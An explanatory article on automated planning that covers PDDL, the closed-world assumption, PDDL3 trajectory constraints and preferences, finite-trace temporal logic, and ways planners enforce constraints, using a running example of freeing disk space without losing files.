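# Trajectory constraints in planning languages, and whether they can restrict planners with learned world models

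## What does a classical planner know, and what does it search for?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a sequence of actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and a goal, and returns a plan, which is a list of actions leading from that situation to the goal.

Some planning languages also let a user restrict the course that a plan takes. The user may forbid a certain state, such as one in which a file no longer exists anywhere, or a certain order of events, such as deleting a file before warning its owner. These restrictions are called trajectory constraints because they apply to a plan's trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through from the initial state to the last. A planner that supports them returns only plans that satisfy them in its description of the world,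 but those plans may still violate them in the world itself. How closely the description matches the world depends partly on where the description came from. A person may have written it, or a program may have learned it from data. Some systems instead use a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows from an action.

Classical planning is the simplest case. The planner starts with complete knowledge of the initial state, and every action has exactly the effects its description lists.

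### The parts of a planning problem

For example, a program might have to free space on a disk that holds two files, a report and a photo. The program can notify the user, load a tape into a tape drive, archive a file by copying it to the tape, and delete a file.

A planner represents such a situation through atoms. An atom is a basic statement about named objects that is true or false in a state, such as exists(report) or archived(photo). Some atoms mention no object at all, such as tape-loaded. The disk example has seven atoms: exists and archived for each of the two files, and then notified, tape-loaded and space-free. A state is simply the set of atoms that are true in it, as in the formal definition that Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, use. At the start both files exist and nothing else has happened, so the initial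 state is

s₀ = {exists(report), exists(photo)}.

Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can take place, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The action model describes the preconditions and effects of every action.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| notify | none | notified becomes true |
| load-tape | none | tape-loaded becomes true |
| archive(f) | exists(f), tape-loaded | archived(f) becomes true |
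| delete(f) | exists(f) | exists(f) becomes false, space-free becomes true |

The variable f stands for any file. Grounding replaces variables with named objects. Here, it turns the four descriptions into six concrete actions, because archive and delete each apply to both the report and the photo.

The rule for computing the next state is short. Bacchus (2000), in *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition*, gives it for the basic kind of action, which planning researchers call a STRIPS action after an early planning program. An action is applicable in a state if its preconditions are true there. The new state contains the old atoms, plus those that the effects make true, minus those that the effects make false. Every other atom keeps its value. If Add(a) and Del(a) are the atoms that an action a makes true and false, the state after a is

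s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

Without the rule that everything else stays the same, the description of delete(f) would also have to state that deleting the report leaves the photo in place, leaves the tape in the drive, and so on for every atom in the model. The rule also means that if the model's author forgets an effect, the planner calculates as if that effect does not occur.

The last component is the goal, a formula that the plan has to make true. Here it is space-free. A plan is a sequence of grounded actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁, and it produces a trajectory s₀, …, sₙ in which each state results from applying the next action to the state before it. The plan is valid if

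- s₀ is the initial state of the problem;
- the preconditions of each action aᵢ are true in sᵢ;
- the goal is true in sₙ.

Mantenoglou and colleagues' definition also requires the trajectory to satisfy a set of constraints. In an ordinary classical problem, this set is empty.

### PDDL, the common input language

Most planners read problems of this form in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A committee under Drew McDermott of Yale University produced the first version for a planning competition in 1998, so that the competing programs could work on the same problems in the same notation. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, almost all new planners support some subset of the language. PDDL is designed to allow this partial support. A file opens with a list of the features it needs, which a planner can check to see whether it can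 handle the problem.

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) write in *PDDL*, the manual for the first version, that the language is meant to express the "physics" of a domain: which statements can be true, which actions are possible and what the actions do. They deliberately left out advice on which actions are good for which goals, which developers of individual planners could add in their own extensions.

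A PDDL description has two parts. The domain contains the atoms and actions, which stay the same from one problem to the next, and the problem contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. The disk example looks like this:

```
(define (domain disk)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:predicates (on-disk ?f) (archived ?f)
               (notified) (tape-loaded) (space-free))
  (:action notify
     :parameters ()
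     :effect (notified))
  (:action load-tape
     :parameters ()
     :effect (tape-loaded))
  (:action archive
     :parameters (?f)
     :precondition (and (on-disk ?f) (tape-loaded))
     :effect (archived ?f))
  (:action delete
     :parameters (?f)
     :precondition (on-disk ?f)
     :effect (and (not (on-disk ?f)) (space-free))))

(define (problem free-space)
  (:domain disk)
  (:objects report photo)
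  (:init (on-disk report) (on-disk photo))
  (:goal (space-free)))
```

Variables start with a question mark, and operators such as "and" come before the things they join. The atom named exists in the table is named on-disk in the code, because PDDL reserves "exists" for the logical quantifier "there is".

The example needs only PDDL's most basic features. Richer subsets of the language allow preconditions with "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", and effects that occur only under a condition. The manual's introductory example, which comes from earlier work by Pednault, involves a briefcase. Moving the briefcase from home to the office also moves whatever is inside it, and one conditional effect that applies to all objects is enough to describe this.

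### What the planner takes to be false

The initial state in the code lists only two of the model's seven atoms. PDDL treats the other five as false because they are not listed, so the tape is not loaded and the photo is not archived.

This convention is the closed-world assumption. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter defined it for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). If a positive fact does not follow from the database, its negation counts as true. In one of his examples, a traveller who finds no entry in an airline timetable for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that this flight does not connect the two cities. In most domains, negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so listing them all would be impractical. Under the opposite convention, the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown.

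Reiter noted that leaving the negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If someone leaves a teacher and student out of the database because they do not know whether the one teaches the other, the database records that the teacher does not teach the student, rather than that the answer is unknown. Likewise, if the photo is already on an old tape and the author of the problem file did not know it, the planner works with a state in which archived(photo) is false. That mistake would lead at most to an unnecessary copy, but others are more serious. If a second program is reading the report at this moment, the planner will treat the deletion as harmless in that respect, because the model has no atom for it.

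Two other assumptions often accompany this one, and Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, lists them separately. Domain closure means that the named individuals are the only ones that exist, so there is no third file on the disk. The unique-names assumption means that different names refer to different individuals, which would be wrong if "report" and "photo" were two names for the same stored data. Bacchus's rules for the 2000 competition were consistent with domain closure, since they required every problem to list all its objects. In other settings, planners can do without some of this knowledge, and the 1998 manual already had an option for open worlds. But the guarantee that a plan respects a constraint depends on these assumptions and on others about the actions.

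With a complete initial state and complete effects, a planner can calculate every later state exactly. It never has to look at the disk.

### The one-step plan

In the initial state four of the six grounded actions are applicable: notify, load-tape, delete(report) and delete(photo). The two archive actions have to wait until the tape is loaded. Take delete(report). Its only precondition, exists(report), is in s₀. Its effects remove that atom and add space-free, which gives

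s₁ = {exists(photo), space-free}.

The goal is true in s₁, so delete(report) is a valid one-step plan. It also destroys the report. Neither exists(report) nor archived(report) is in s₁, so both are false under the closed-world assumption. The planner has made no mistake, because the goal is to free space and nothing in the problem counts the loss of a file against a plan.

A more careful plan is also valid: load-tape, archive(report), delete(report). It leaves the report on the tape but takes three steps, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan will return delete(report) or delete(photo) instead. Nothing in the model makes one file preferable to the other.

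The lossy outcome is common in this model. The seven atoms allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the six actions can reach 40 of them from the initial state. The goal is true in 30 of these 40, and in 20 of those 30 at least one file is on neither the disk nor the tape. Real problems are too large to count this way. Each additional file adds two atoms, so a disk with 50 files has 103 atoms and about 10³¹ combinations. Planners therefore construct states as the search reaches them instead of listing them all in advance.

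The planner searches through sequences of actions and the states that the model predicts for them. It outputs a text list of action names with their objects. Some other component, such as a script, a robot controller or a person, carries the actions out. The search tests only whether a plan is valid with respect to the model. The plan is still valid if the deletion command fails because the disk is write-protected, or if the tape turns out to be blank after the copy.

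### What a goal on the final state cannot express

The obvious remedy is to state the goal more fully. In the briefcase example of Ghallab and colleagues, the owner wants the briefcase and a dictionary at the office, but the paycheck in the briefcase should stay at home. The goal therefore includes the condition that the paycheck is at home, and a valid plan has to take the paycheck out before the briefcase leaves. Without that condition, a plan that carried the paycheck to the office would also be valid.

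The same method works for the disk if the goal requires free space and also requires that each file either exists or is archived. The one-step plan then fails, and the shortest valid plans load the tape, archive a file and delete that file. But this depends on the model having no action that restores a deleted file, and on archive(f) needing a file that still exists. A file deleted before it is archived will therefore still be missing and unarchived in the final state, which violates the goal.

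Suppose for a moment that the model had one more action, fetch(f), which needs a loaded tape, obtains a copy of the file from a colleague's computer and writes it to the tape. Now compare two plans:

- load-tape, archive(report), delete(report)
- delete(report), load-tape, fetch(report)

Both plans end in the state {exists(photo), tape-loaded, archived(report), space-free}. But the second plan passes through two states in which the report is on neither the disk nor the tape, and if the colleague's computer is off, the report stays lost. A goal is a condition on the last state alone, so two plans that end in the same state either both satisfy it or both fail it. Therefore no goal over these atoms can express "never lose a file on the way".

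Order raises the same difficulty, which the original four actions are enough to show. A user who wants a warning before any deletion might add notified to the goal. The plans "notify, delete(report)" and "delete(report), notify" both end in {exists(photo), notified, space-free}. The second sends the warning too late for anyone to object, but any goal that rules it out also rules out the first.

One could enforce this order by adding `notified` to the preconditions of `delete(f)`, but that would change what the model describes. The disk can delete a file without notice, but the user does not want it to. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) allows for rules of this kind, such as legal requirements or operating procedures, which every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limitations.

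The first version of PDDL already had a field for safety constraints. In the manual's example, which was close to the disk problem, a software agent should avoid deleting files that are not backed up on tape. But the constraint only had to hold in the plan's last state. A plan could violate it midway, so the plan with fetch(report) would have passed. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's versions from the main planning conference, the competition subset of 2000 left the field out, along with other features that the 1998 competition had not used.

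For the next several years, a PDDL goal applied only to the final state. Gerevini and Long changed this in PDDL3, for the competition that followed their 2005 report. A PDDL3 plan is valid if its whole trajectory satisfies the goal, which can include conditions on the states along the way, written with operators such as "always" and "sometime-before".

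## How are forbidden states and forbidden sequences written down?

PDDL3 grew out of a concern with plan quality more than with safety. Earlier competitions had focused heavily on how quickly planners found a plan. For the fifth International Planning Competition, Gerevini and Long wanted to give more weight to the plans themselves, but in domains without numbers, existing versions of PDDL could express a plan's quality only in terms of its size. They added trajectory constraints to the language, along with preferences, which are goals or constraints that a plan may break for a penalty. Many of their examples are about running operations well, such as using every airplane in a fleet or not sending a truck to the same place twice.

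Constraints normally go in the problem file, in a field called `:constraints`. Gerevini and Long also allowed this field in the domain file, because some constraints might be "safety conditions, or operating conditions". A constraint in the domain file applies to every problem in the domain, as if it were added to each goal. It must also be a hard constraint, because *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0*, by Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues, allows preferences in the constraints field of a problem file but not in that of a domain file.

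### The operators

A PDDL3 constraint consists of an operator and one or two formulas, written φ and ψ below, each of which is true or false in a single state. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) defines all ten operators over a trajectory s₀, …, sₙ and counts time in steps.

| Constraint | What the trajectory must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
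| at end φ | φ is true in sₙ | The disk has free space at the end. |
| always φ | φ is true in every state | A fragile block never has another block on it. |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | Truck 2 is in Paris at some point. |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken run of states | A truck visits a city no more than once. |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is true in sᵢ, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j < i | A truck goes to city 1 only after it has been to city 2. |
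| sometime-after φ ψ | if φ is true in sᵢ, ψ is true in some sⱼ with j ≥ i | If a used taxi is at the depot, it is clean then or later. |
| within t φ | φ is true in some sᵢ with i ≤ t | The tape is in the drive by step 3. |
| always-within t φ ψ | if φ is true in sᵢ, ψ is true in some sⱼ with i ≤ j ≤ i + t | A rover low on energy reaches a charger within 10 steps. |
| hold-during u₁ u₂ φ | φ is true in every sᵢ with u₁ ≤ i < u₂ | The photo is on the disk in s₂, s₃ and s₄. |
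| hold-after t φ | φ is true in some sᵢ with i > t | The truck is at the depot at some point after step 20. |

If the trajectory is too short to get past u₁ or t, the last two operators require φ in the final state instead.

Some of the names are misleading. At-most-once allows φ to stay true for any length of time, as long as it does not become true again after becoming false. Hold-after, in this definition, requires φ in only one state after step t, although the name suggests that φ stays true from then on. Gerevini and Long's original version instead requires φ in the last state if the plan runs past time t.

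The constraint (sometime-before φ ψ) lists the later event first. If φ is true in any state, ψ must have been true in a strictly earlier one. An action that makes φ and ψ true at the same time therefore breaks the constraint, unless ψ was also true earlier. If φ is true in the initial state, no plan can satisfy the constraint, because there is no earlier state. In contrast, (sometime-after φ ψ) can be satisfied by ψ being true in the same state as φ. Neither constraint requires φ to ever be true.

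The position of "for all" can also change a rule's meaning. Gerevini and Long compare two rules about toy blocks. If "for all" is inside "sometime", all the blocks must be on the table in the same state. If it is outside, each block must be on the table at some point, but not necessarily together. With "always", both positions mean the same thing.

### Two constraints for the disk

The user of the disk in the running example wants two things that a goal on the final state could not guarantee: no file may ever be lost, and the warning must come before any deletion. In PDDL3 they look like this:

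```
(:constraints
  (and (always (forall (?f)
                 (or (on-disk ?f) (archived ?f))))
       (sometime-before (space-free) (notified))))
```

The domain's list of requirements also needs entries for constraints, "or" and "for all".

The one-step plan delete(report) now violates both constraints. In s₁ the report is on neither the disk nor the tape, and space-free is true although notified was false in s₀. The plan that deletes the report and then fetches a colleague's copy also fails. It ends in an acceptable state, but "always" applies to the two states in between as well.

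A valid plan has to delete some file f, because nothing else frees space. Before that it has to archive f, and before archiving f it has to load the tape. The notice also has to precede the deletion. This makes four different actions, so no valid plan is shorter. Three of them, load-tape, archive(f) and delete(f), can occur only in that order, while notify can go in front of any of the three. For the report the shortest valid plans are

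- notify, load-tape, archive(report), delete(report)
- load-tape, notify, archive(report), delete(report)
- load-tape, archive(report), notify, delete(report)

There are three more for the photo, so six in all.

These plans satisfy the constraints as written, but that is not always what the user intended. In the third plan, the notice goes out immediately before the deletion, so the owner has hardly any time to object. Also, no action makes notified false again, so a longer plan could go on to archive and delete the photo without a second notice.

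Alternatively, archived(f) could be a precondition of delete(f), which works as long as delete is the only action that can remove a file. If someone later adds an action that formats the whole disk, they have to remember to repeat the condition there. The "always" constraint already applies to the new action, provided its description lists the files it removes. *Polyscene* (2026), which applies planning to writing scenarios, gives the same reason for using a trajectory constraint. Its rule is that an embargo can be in force only while a cartel is coordinated. As a precondition, the rule would have to appear in every action that could divide the cartel.

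### Preferences and their price

Both constraints so far are hard, so a planner that cannot satisfy them returns no plan. A preference never makes a plan invalid. Breaking it only worsens the plan's score, which the problem file defines in a formula called the metric. Suppose the user keeps the rule about notice as a hard constraint but turns the rule about lost files into a preference named keep:

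```
(:constraints
  (and (sometime-before (space-free) (notified))
       (preference keep
         (always (forall (?f)
                   (or (on-disk ?f) (archived ?f)))))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-time) (* 1 (is-violated keep))))
```

The expression `(is-violated keep)` is 1 if the plan breaks the preference and 0 otherwise. The number in front of it, here 1, is the weight. If every action takes one unit of time, the two best candidates score as follows, where a lower score is better.

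| Plan | Time | Score with weight 1 | Score with weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| notify, delete(report) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| notify, load-tape, archive(report), delete(report) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a weight of 1, the best plan destroys the report, because doing so saves two units of time and adds a penalty of only one. With a weight of 3, the best plan archives the report. But if loading the tape takes five units instead of one, time plus penalty comes to 8 for the archiving plan and still 5 for the destructive one, so the best plan destroys the report again. A weight large enough to protect the report in one problem can therefore be too small in another.

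Gerevini and Long were aware of this difficulty. For a constraint to take priority over time or fuel, its weight has to exceed any amount of time or fuel that a plan could save by breaking it, and the user may not be able to know that amount. They suggested a metric that adds the violation to 1 − 1/(total time). The second term is always below 1, so a plan that satisfies the constraint scores better than one that breaks it, however long it takes. In their worked example with ordinary weights, someone has to finish three jobs and would also like to take a coffee break, to take it when colleagues do, and to review a paper. The plan that satisfies all three wishes takes eight hours and scores 40. The plan that ignores them takes four hours and scores 27, which makes it the preferred plan because lower scores are better.

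PDDL3 also records only whether a plan violated a preference, not how long or how badly. In the code above, "for all" is inside the preference, so losing one file incurs the same penalty as losing all of them, and after the first loss the preference no longer favors plans that keep the rest. If the user moves "for all" outside, each file gets its own preference and each lost file adds a penalty.

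In practice, the weights on preferences reflect what the designer cares about. Gerevini and Long's *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* describes a competition problem in which trucks buy goods at markets and bring them to a depot. Each failure to store goods adds a penalty of 4 to 12 points. Breaking most of the rules on how the trucks buy and deliver goods, such as visiting each market at most once, adds 1 to 3. Only two rules, which keep the stocks of certain goods in balance, have larger penalties than the storage goals, at 13 each. A user who relies on a preference for safety needs to give it a larger weight than the goals.

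Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, rewrite the problem so that a plan ends with one extra action for each preference. This action is either "collect", which carries no penalty but is available only if the plan satisfied the preference, or "forgo", which carries a penalty equal to the preference's weight.

### Linear temporal logic on finite sequences

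The PDDL3 operators are a small selection from an older language, linear temporal logic, which computer scientists introduced to specify how concurrent programs should behave. Such programs may run indefinitely, so the original logic describes infinite sequences of states. Plans are finite, but planning researchers had often applied the logic to them without much discussion of the difference. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examined the finite version, LTLf.

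LTLf combines atoms with "not", "and" and two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until):

- X φ is true at sᵢ if there is a next state and φ is true in it.
- φ U ψ is true at sᵢ if ψ is true at some sⱼ with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true in every state from sᵢ up to but not including sⱼ.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at s₀. Other operators are abbreviations. F φ, "eventually φ", stands for true U φ. G φ, "always φ", stands for ¬F ¬φ. The two disk constraints then become

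G (on-disk(f) ∨ archived(f)), once for each file f,

¬(¬notified U space-free).

The second formula rules out trajectories in which notified stays false until space-free becomes true. This matches the strict reading of sometime-before, because "until" requires notified to be false only in the states before the one where space-free is true.

What LTLf adds is the freedom to put one temporal operator inside another. Each PDDL3 operator is a fixed pattern, and the grammar does not allow a user to combine them in this way. Sometime-after, for example, is G (φ → F ψ) packaged as a single operator. Gerevini and Long left out free nesting and "until" partly to spare the competitors work, and they named rules that they lost as a result. One is that every time a truck arrives at the depot, it must stay there until loaded. In LTLf this is

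G (at-depot → (at-depot U loaded)).

Nesting temporal operators does not always add anything. G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever on an infinite sequence, but on a finite one it requires only that φ is true in the last state. This is because every state, including the last, must have φ at or after it, and nothing follows the last state. De Giacomo and Vardi show that F G φ reduces to the same requirement. LTLf also cannot express some simple patterns, such as a trajectory having an even number of states. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a richer logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions and can express such patterns.

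### Broken for good, or still open

A planner builds a plan step by step, so it matters whether an unfinished plan has already broken a constraint. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) divides the five untimed trajectory operators on this basis. Once the beginning of a plan breaks an always, at-most-once or sometime-before constraint, no continuation can repair it. Nothing can repair the disk plan after delete(report), so the planner can abandon every plan that starts this way.

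Sometime and sometime-after require an event that may still happen later in the plan, so a plan can fail them only when it ends. If the user also wants the photo on tape at some point, the plan "notify, load-tape" has not yet met that requirement, but it has not failed either. Deadlines fall between the two groups, because a within constraint can still be met until step t, but if φ has not been true by then, the failure is permanent.

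The distinction concerns the constraint alone, but the action model can determine whether the constraint can still be satisfied. If the planner deletes the photo before archiving it, "sometime archived(photo)" alone doesn't rule out archiving it later, but no action can copy a deleted file. The distinction also matters if execution stops halfway. As long as the model has been accurate, an always constraint has held up to that point, but the event required by a sometime-after constraint may not have happened.

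Later work often keeps to these five operators. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems in natural language for language models, supports exactly these.

### Constraints on actions

PDDL3 constraints describe the states a plan passes through, not the actions it uses. Gerevini and Long saw value in constraining actions too but left this out of the first version. In 2021, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* still noted that PDDL had no way to require, exclude or order particular actions.

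The gap matters because different actions can produce the same states. Suppose the disk model had another action, shred(f), with the same preconditions and effects as delete(f). Real shredding also overwrites the data beyond recovery, but the model has no atom for that. If two plans differ only in their last action, shred(report) or delete(report), they have identical state trajectories, so any state constraint that rules out one also rules out the other. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) uses a similar pair of plans to show that state constraints cannot replace action constraints.

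Bonassi and colleagues apply the PDDL3 operators to action names. A user can forbid shredding with an always constraint that permits every action except shred(f). At-most-once becomes stricter because it counts occurrences of an action instead of unbroken runs of states. They also add two operators. Always-next φ ψ requires every action of type φ to be followed immediately by one of type ψ, so a plan cannot end with an action of type φ. Pattern φ₁ … φₖ requires the plan to contain actions of these types in this order, but allows other actions in between.

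Without such a language, someone has to change the model, for instance by adding an atom shredded(f) that only shred(f) makes true. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) points to the same limit in PDDL3, whose constraint syntax alone cannot express rules about actions, or rules about states that need a new predicate.

### Numbers, clocks and the past

Formulas in PDDL3 constraints may compare numbers. A user can require an airplane always to keep a certain amount of fuel, or keep a vehicle out of a forbidden area by limiting its coordinates. Bonassi and colleagues found little planning research on constraints of this kind, and their 2024 paper covers numeric conditions and the timed operators. They show that a step counter τ removes the need for most timed operators. For example, "within t φ" is the same as "sometime (φ and τ ≤ t)". Always-within needs one more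 variable, which records when the current deadline started.

Counting steps is not enough when actions take different amounts of time. For example, one stage of a factory recipe may have to start within minutes of another. In *Temporal Planning with Temporal Metric Trajectory Constraints*, Micheli and Scala therefore put timing constraints on individual occurrences of actions.

Other researchers look at the trajectory from its end. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, write constraints with operators that refer only to earlier states. Y φ means that φ was true in the previous state, O φ that φ has been true at least once so far, and H φ that φ has been true in every state so far. φ S ψ means that ψ was true at some point and that φ has been true ever since. The rule about notice becomes

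H (space-free → Y O notified).

In every state so far, if space is free, then notified was true in some earlier state. To give the owner at least one step to object, the user can write H (space-free → Y Y notified) instead. This removes the two shortest plans in which notify comes immediately before the deletion and leaves the other four. PDDL3 has no operator for such a minimum delay.

De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a passenger who must pay a fare (f) before boarding a bus (b): H (b → Y (¬b S f)). If b is true only at the moment of boarding, the formula requires a new fare for every ride. "Sometime-before b f" would let a single payment cover every ride, just as one notice covers every deletion on the disk.

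Pure-past logic can express the same properties as LTLf, but converting formulas between them is hard. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes the conversion as at least exponential in the worst case, and the best methods that De Giacomo and colleagues knew of were triply exponential. They therefore advise writing a rule about the past directly in pure-past logic. A pure-past formula has a definite truth value in every state the search reaches, whereas the truth of an LTLf formula may depend on how the plan continues.

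## How does a planner obey a constraint, and what does it cost?

A planner can enforce an "always" constraint by checking each state its search reaches and discarding those that break the rule. In the disk example, it would discard the state after delete(report) and try something else. For an ordering constraint, the planner must also keep some record of the past with each state, because a state where space is free and the notice has gone out doesn't show which happened first.

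There are four main ways to make a planner obey a constraint. The planner can rewrite the constraint's formula after every action, track the constraint with an automaton, or handle it in purpose-built search code. Alternatively, a separate program can compile the problem into an equivalent one without constraints before the search starts. All four methods accept the same plans, but they differ in how large the problem becomes and in how much help the search gets in finding a plan that complies.

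### Rewriting the formula after each action

TLPlan, a planner that Bacchus and Kabanza developed in the 1990s, keeps the record in the formula itself. They first used temporal formulas to guide search. A 1998 paper in the University of Toronto's list of papers on TLPlan extended the approach to goals about the whole course of a plan.

The technique is formula progression. It takes a formula that the trajectory must satisfy from the current state s onward and computes what the trajectory must satisfy from the next state onward. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

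- An atom becomes "true" if it is in s and "false" if it is not.
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ, where φ′ is the result of progressing φ through s.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

"Not", "and" and "or" stay where they are and apply to the progressed parts.

The rule that the report must not be lost is written G (on-disk(report) ∨ archived(report)). The part in brackets is true in the initial state, so the formula progresses to itself. After delete(report), both atoms are false and the formula becomes "false". No continuation can satisfy that, so TLPlan drops every plan that begins with delete(report).

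The rule about notice, ¬(¬notified U space-free), also progresses to itself in the initial state. If the next action is notify, the formula becomes "true" in the new state and the planner never has to check it again. If the next action is delete(report), it becomes "false". When a plan stops, there is no next state, so the planner evaluates the remaining formula on the last state alone.

Progression works well for rules that a plan can break for good, because the planner can discard a plan as soon as it breaks one. It helps much less with a requirement that something happen eventually. The formula F archived(photo) stays the same until the photo is on tape, whether the planner has just loaded the tape, sent a notice or deleted the photo beyond recovery. Baier, Hussell, Bacchus and McIlraith (ICAPS *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning*, 2006) saw no obvious way to use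 a partly evaluated formula to guide the search towards satisfying it.

### Tracking the constraint with an automaton

Most modern planners guide their search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. To compute one common estimate, the planner solves a simplified problem from the current state, in which actions never make anything false, and counts the actions in its solution. This estimate depends only on the goal and the actions' preconditions and effects, so a constraint formula stored elsewhere does not influence it.

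Baier and McIlraith, in *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (2006), therefore moved the formula into the planning problem. They translate it into a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states of its own and reads the trajectory one state at a time. For the rule about notice, three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | What the disk's next state contains | New automaton state |
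|---|---|---|
| waiting | space-free | violated |
| waiting | notified, but not space-free | cleared |
| waiting | neither | waiting |
| cleared | anything | cleared |
| violated | anything | violated |

The automaton starts in "waiting" and reads the initial state first. A plan satisfies the constraint if the automaton ends in one of its accepting states, "waiting" or "cleared". New atoms in the planning problem record which state the automaton is in, extra effects update them after each action, and the goal requires the automaton to end in an accepting state. The result is an ordinary planning problem, so the usual heuristics apply. If the user wants the photo on tape at some point, the heuristic's estimate now falls when the planner loads the tape, because that brings the automaton's accepting state one action closer.

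The translation adds a file argument to the atoms that record the automaton's state, so "for all" doesn't require a separate automaton for every file. In Baier and McIlraith's tests on standard domains, their method consistently beat TLPlan, often by orders of magnitude. The planner in the 2006 workshop paper combines the two approaches, using automata to estimate how far a plan is from satisfying each preference and TLPlan's own checks to discard plans that have already broken a hard constraint.

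The drawback is that an LTLf formula may need a deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one state at a time, whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length (Zaman and Neary, 2026, *When Automata Meet Streams*). Baier and McIlraith use nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once. Their size can still be exponential, but not doubly exponential. Torres and Baier (2015) published a translation that stays polynomial, but it inserts bookkeeping actions between the real ones, so the planner has to find a much longer sequence.

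### Planners with built-in support

Some planners read PDDL3 constraints directly. SGPlan splits a problem into smaller parts, and OPTIC adapts its heuristics to take constraints into account. In principle, such a planner can fit its search to the constraints more closely than a general-purpose planner solving a translated problem. But the built-in support works only in that planner, whereas a compiler's output can go to any planner that accepts the features it uses, including future ones. The division between built-in support and compilation is not strict, since Bonassi and colleagues count MIPS-XXL among the planners with built-in support but also cite the 2006 paper on it among the compilation approaches.

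### Compilation by regression

Bonassi and colleagues' own compiler, TCORE, accepts only the five untimed PDDL3 operators and does without automata. Its main tool is regression, which computes what must be true before an action for a given formula to be true after it. To regress a formula φ through an action a, TCORE replaces every atom f in φ with

Γ_f(a) ∨ (f ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(a)).

Here Γ_f(a) is the condition under which a makes f true, and Γ_¬f(a) is the condition under which a makes f false. In words, f is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. The result, R(φ, a), is true in a state exactly when φ is true in the state that a produces from it.

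For the disk, the formula is on-disk(report) ∨ archived(report) and the action is delete(report):

- The action always makes on-disk(report) false and never makes it true, so this atom regresses to "false".
- The action does not affect archived(report), so this atom regresses to itself.
- The whole formula therefore regresses to archived(report).

After delete(report), the report still exists somewhere if and only if it was on tape beforehand, so TCORE adds archived(report) to the action's preconditions. Deleting the report does not affect the photo, so the corresponding formula for the photo regresses to itself, and TCORE can leave that formula out.

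The remaining operators need monitoring atoms. TCORE uses a "seen" atom to record that a formula has been true at least once, and a "hold" atom to record that a constraint is currently satisfied. It changes every action a as follows.

| Constraint | Monitoring atom | a becomes unavailable if | Added effects of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| always φ | none | R(¬φ, a) | none |
| at-most-once φ | seen-φ | R(φ, a), seen-φ and ¬φ | seen-φ becomes true if R(φ, a) |
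| sometime-before φ ψ | seen-ψ | R(φ, a) and ¬seen-ψ | seen-ψ becomes true if R(ψ, a) |
| sometime φ | hold | never | hold becomes true if R(φ, a) |
| sometime-after φ ψ | hold | never | hold becomes true if R(ψ, a), and false if R(φ, a) and ¬R(ψ, a) |

TCORE enforces always, at-most-once and sometime-before by blocking actions that would violate them, because no later action can repair such a violation. It turns sometime and sometime-after into subgoals by adding their "hold" atoms to the goal. It sets the monitoring atoms to match the initial state. If that state already violates an always or sometime-before constraint, TCORE reports the problem as unsolvable.

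For the rule about notice, φ is space-free and ψ is notified. Deleting a file always frees space, so both delete actions acquire the precondition seen-notified, and notify acquires the effect of making that atom true. Two of the compiled actions look like this:

```
(:action notify
   :parameters ()
   :effect (and (notified) (seen-notified)))
(:action delete-report
   :parameters ()
   :precondition (and (on-disk report) (archived report)
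                      (seen-notified))
   :effect (and (not (on-disk report)) (space-free)))
```

The action for deleting the photo changes in the same way, while load-tape and the two archive actions stay the same. In this model, seen-notified always has the same value as notified because no action withdraws a notice. If a notice could expire, only seen-notified would still record that it had been sent. The precondition also reproduces the strict meaning of sometime-before, because the planner checks seen-notified before the action takes effect.

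TCORE derives these preconditions from the constraint and the actions' listed effects. So if someone adds an action that formats the disk, running TCORE again gives that action the precondition that every file is on tape.

Bonassi and colleagues prove that the original problem has a solution if and only if the compiled one has. The proof uses the property of regression above. The added effects change only monitoring atoms, so every ordinary atom has the same value in both versions. TCORE blocks an action exactly when its result would break a constraint, and the "hold" atoms are all true at the end exactly when no requirement is outstanding. For LiftedTCORE, their extension of TCORE, Mantenoglou and colleagues prove the stronger result that a sequence of actions is a valid plan for the original problem if and only if it is valid for the compiled one. The six four-step plans that satisfied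 the disk's constraints are therefore also the shortest plans in the compiled problem.

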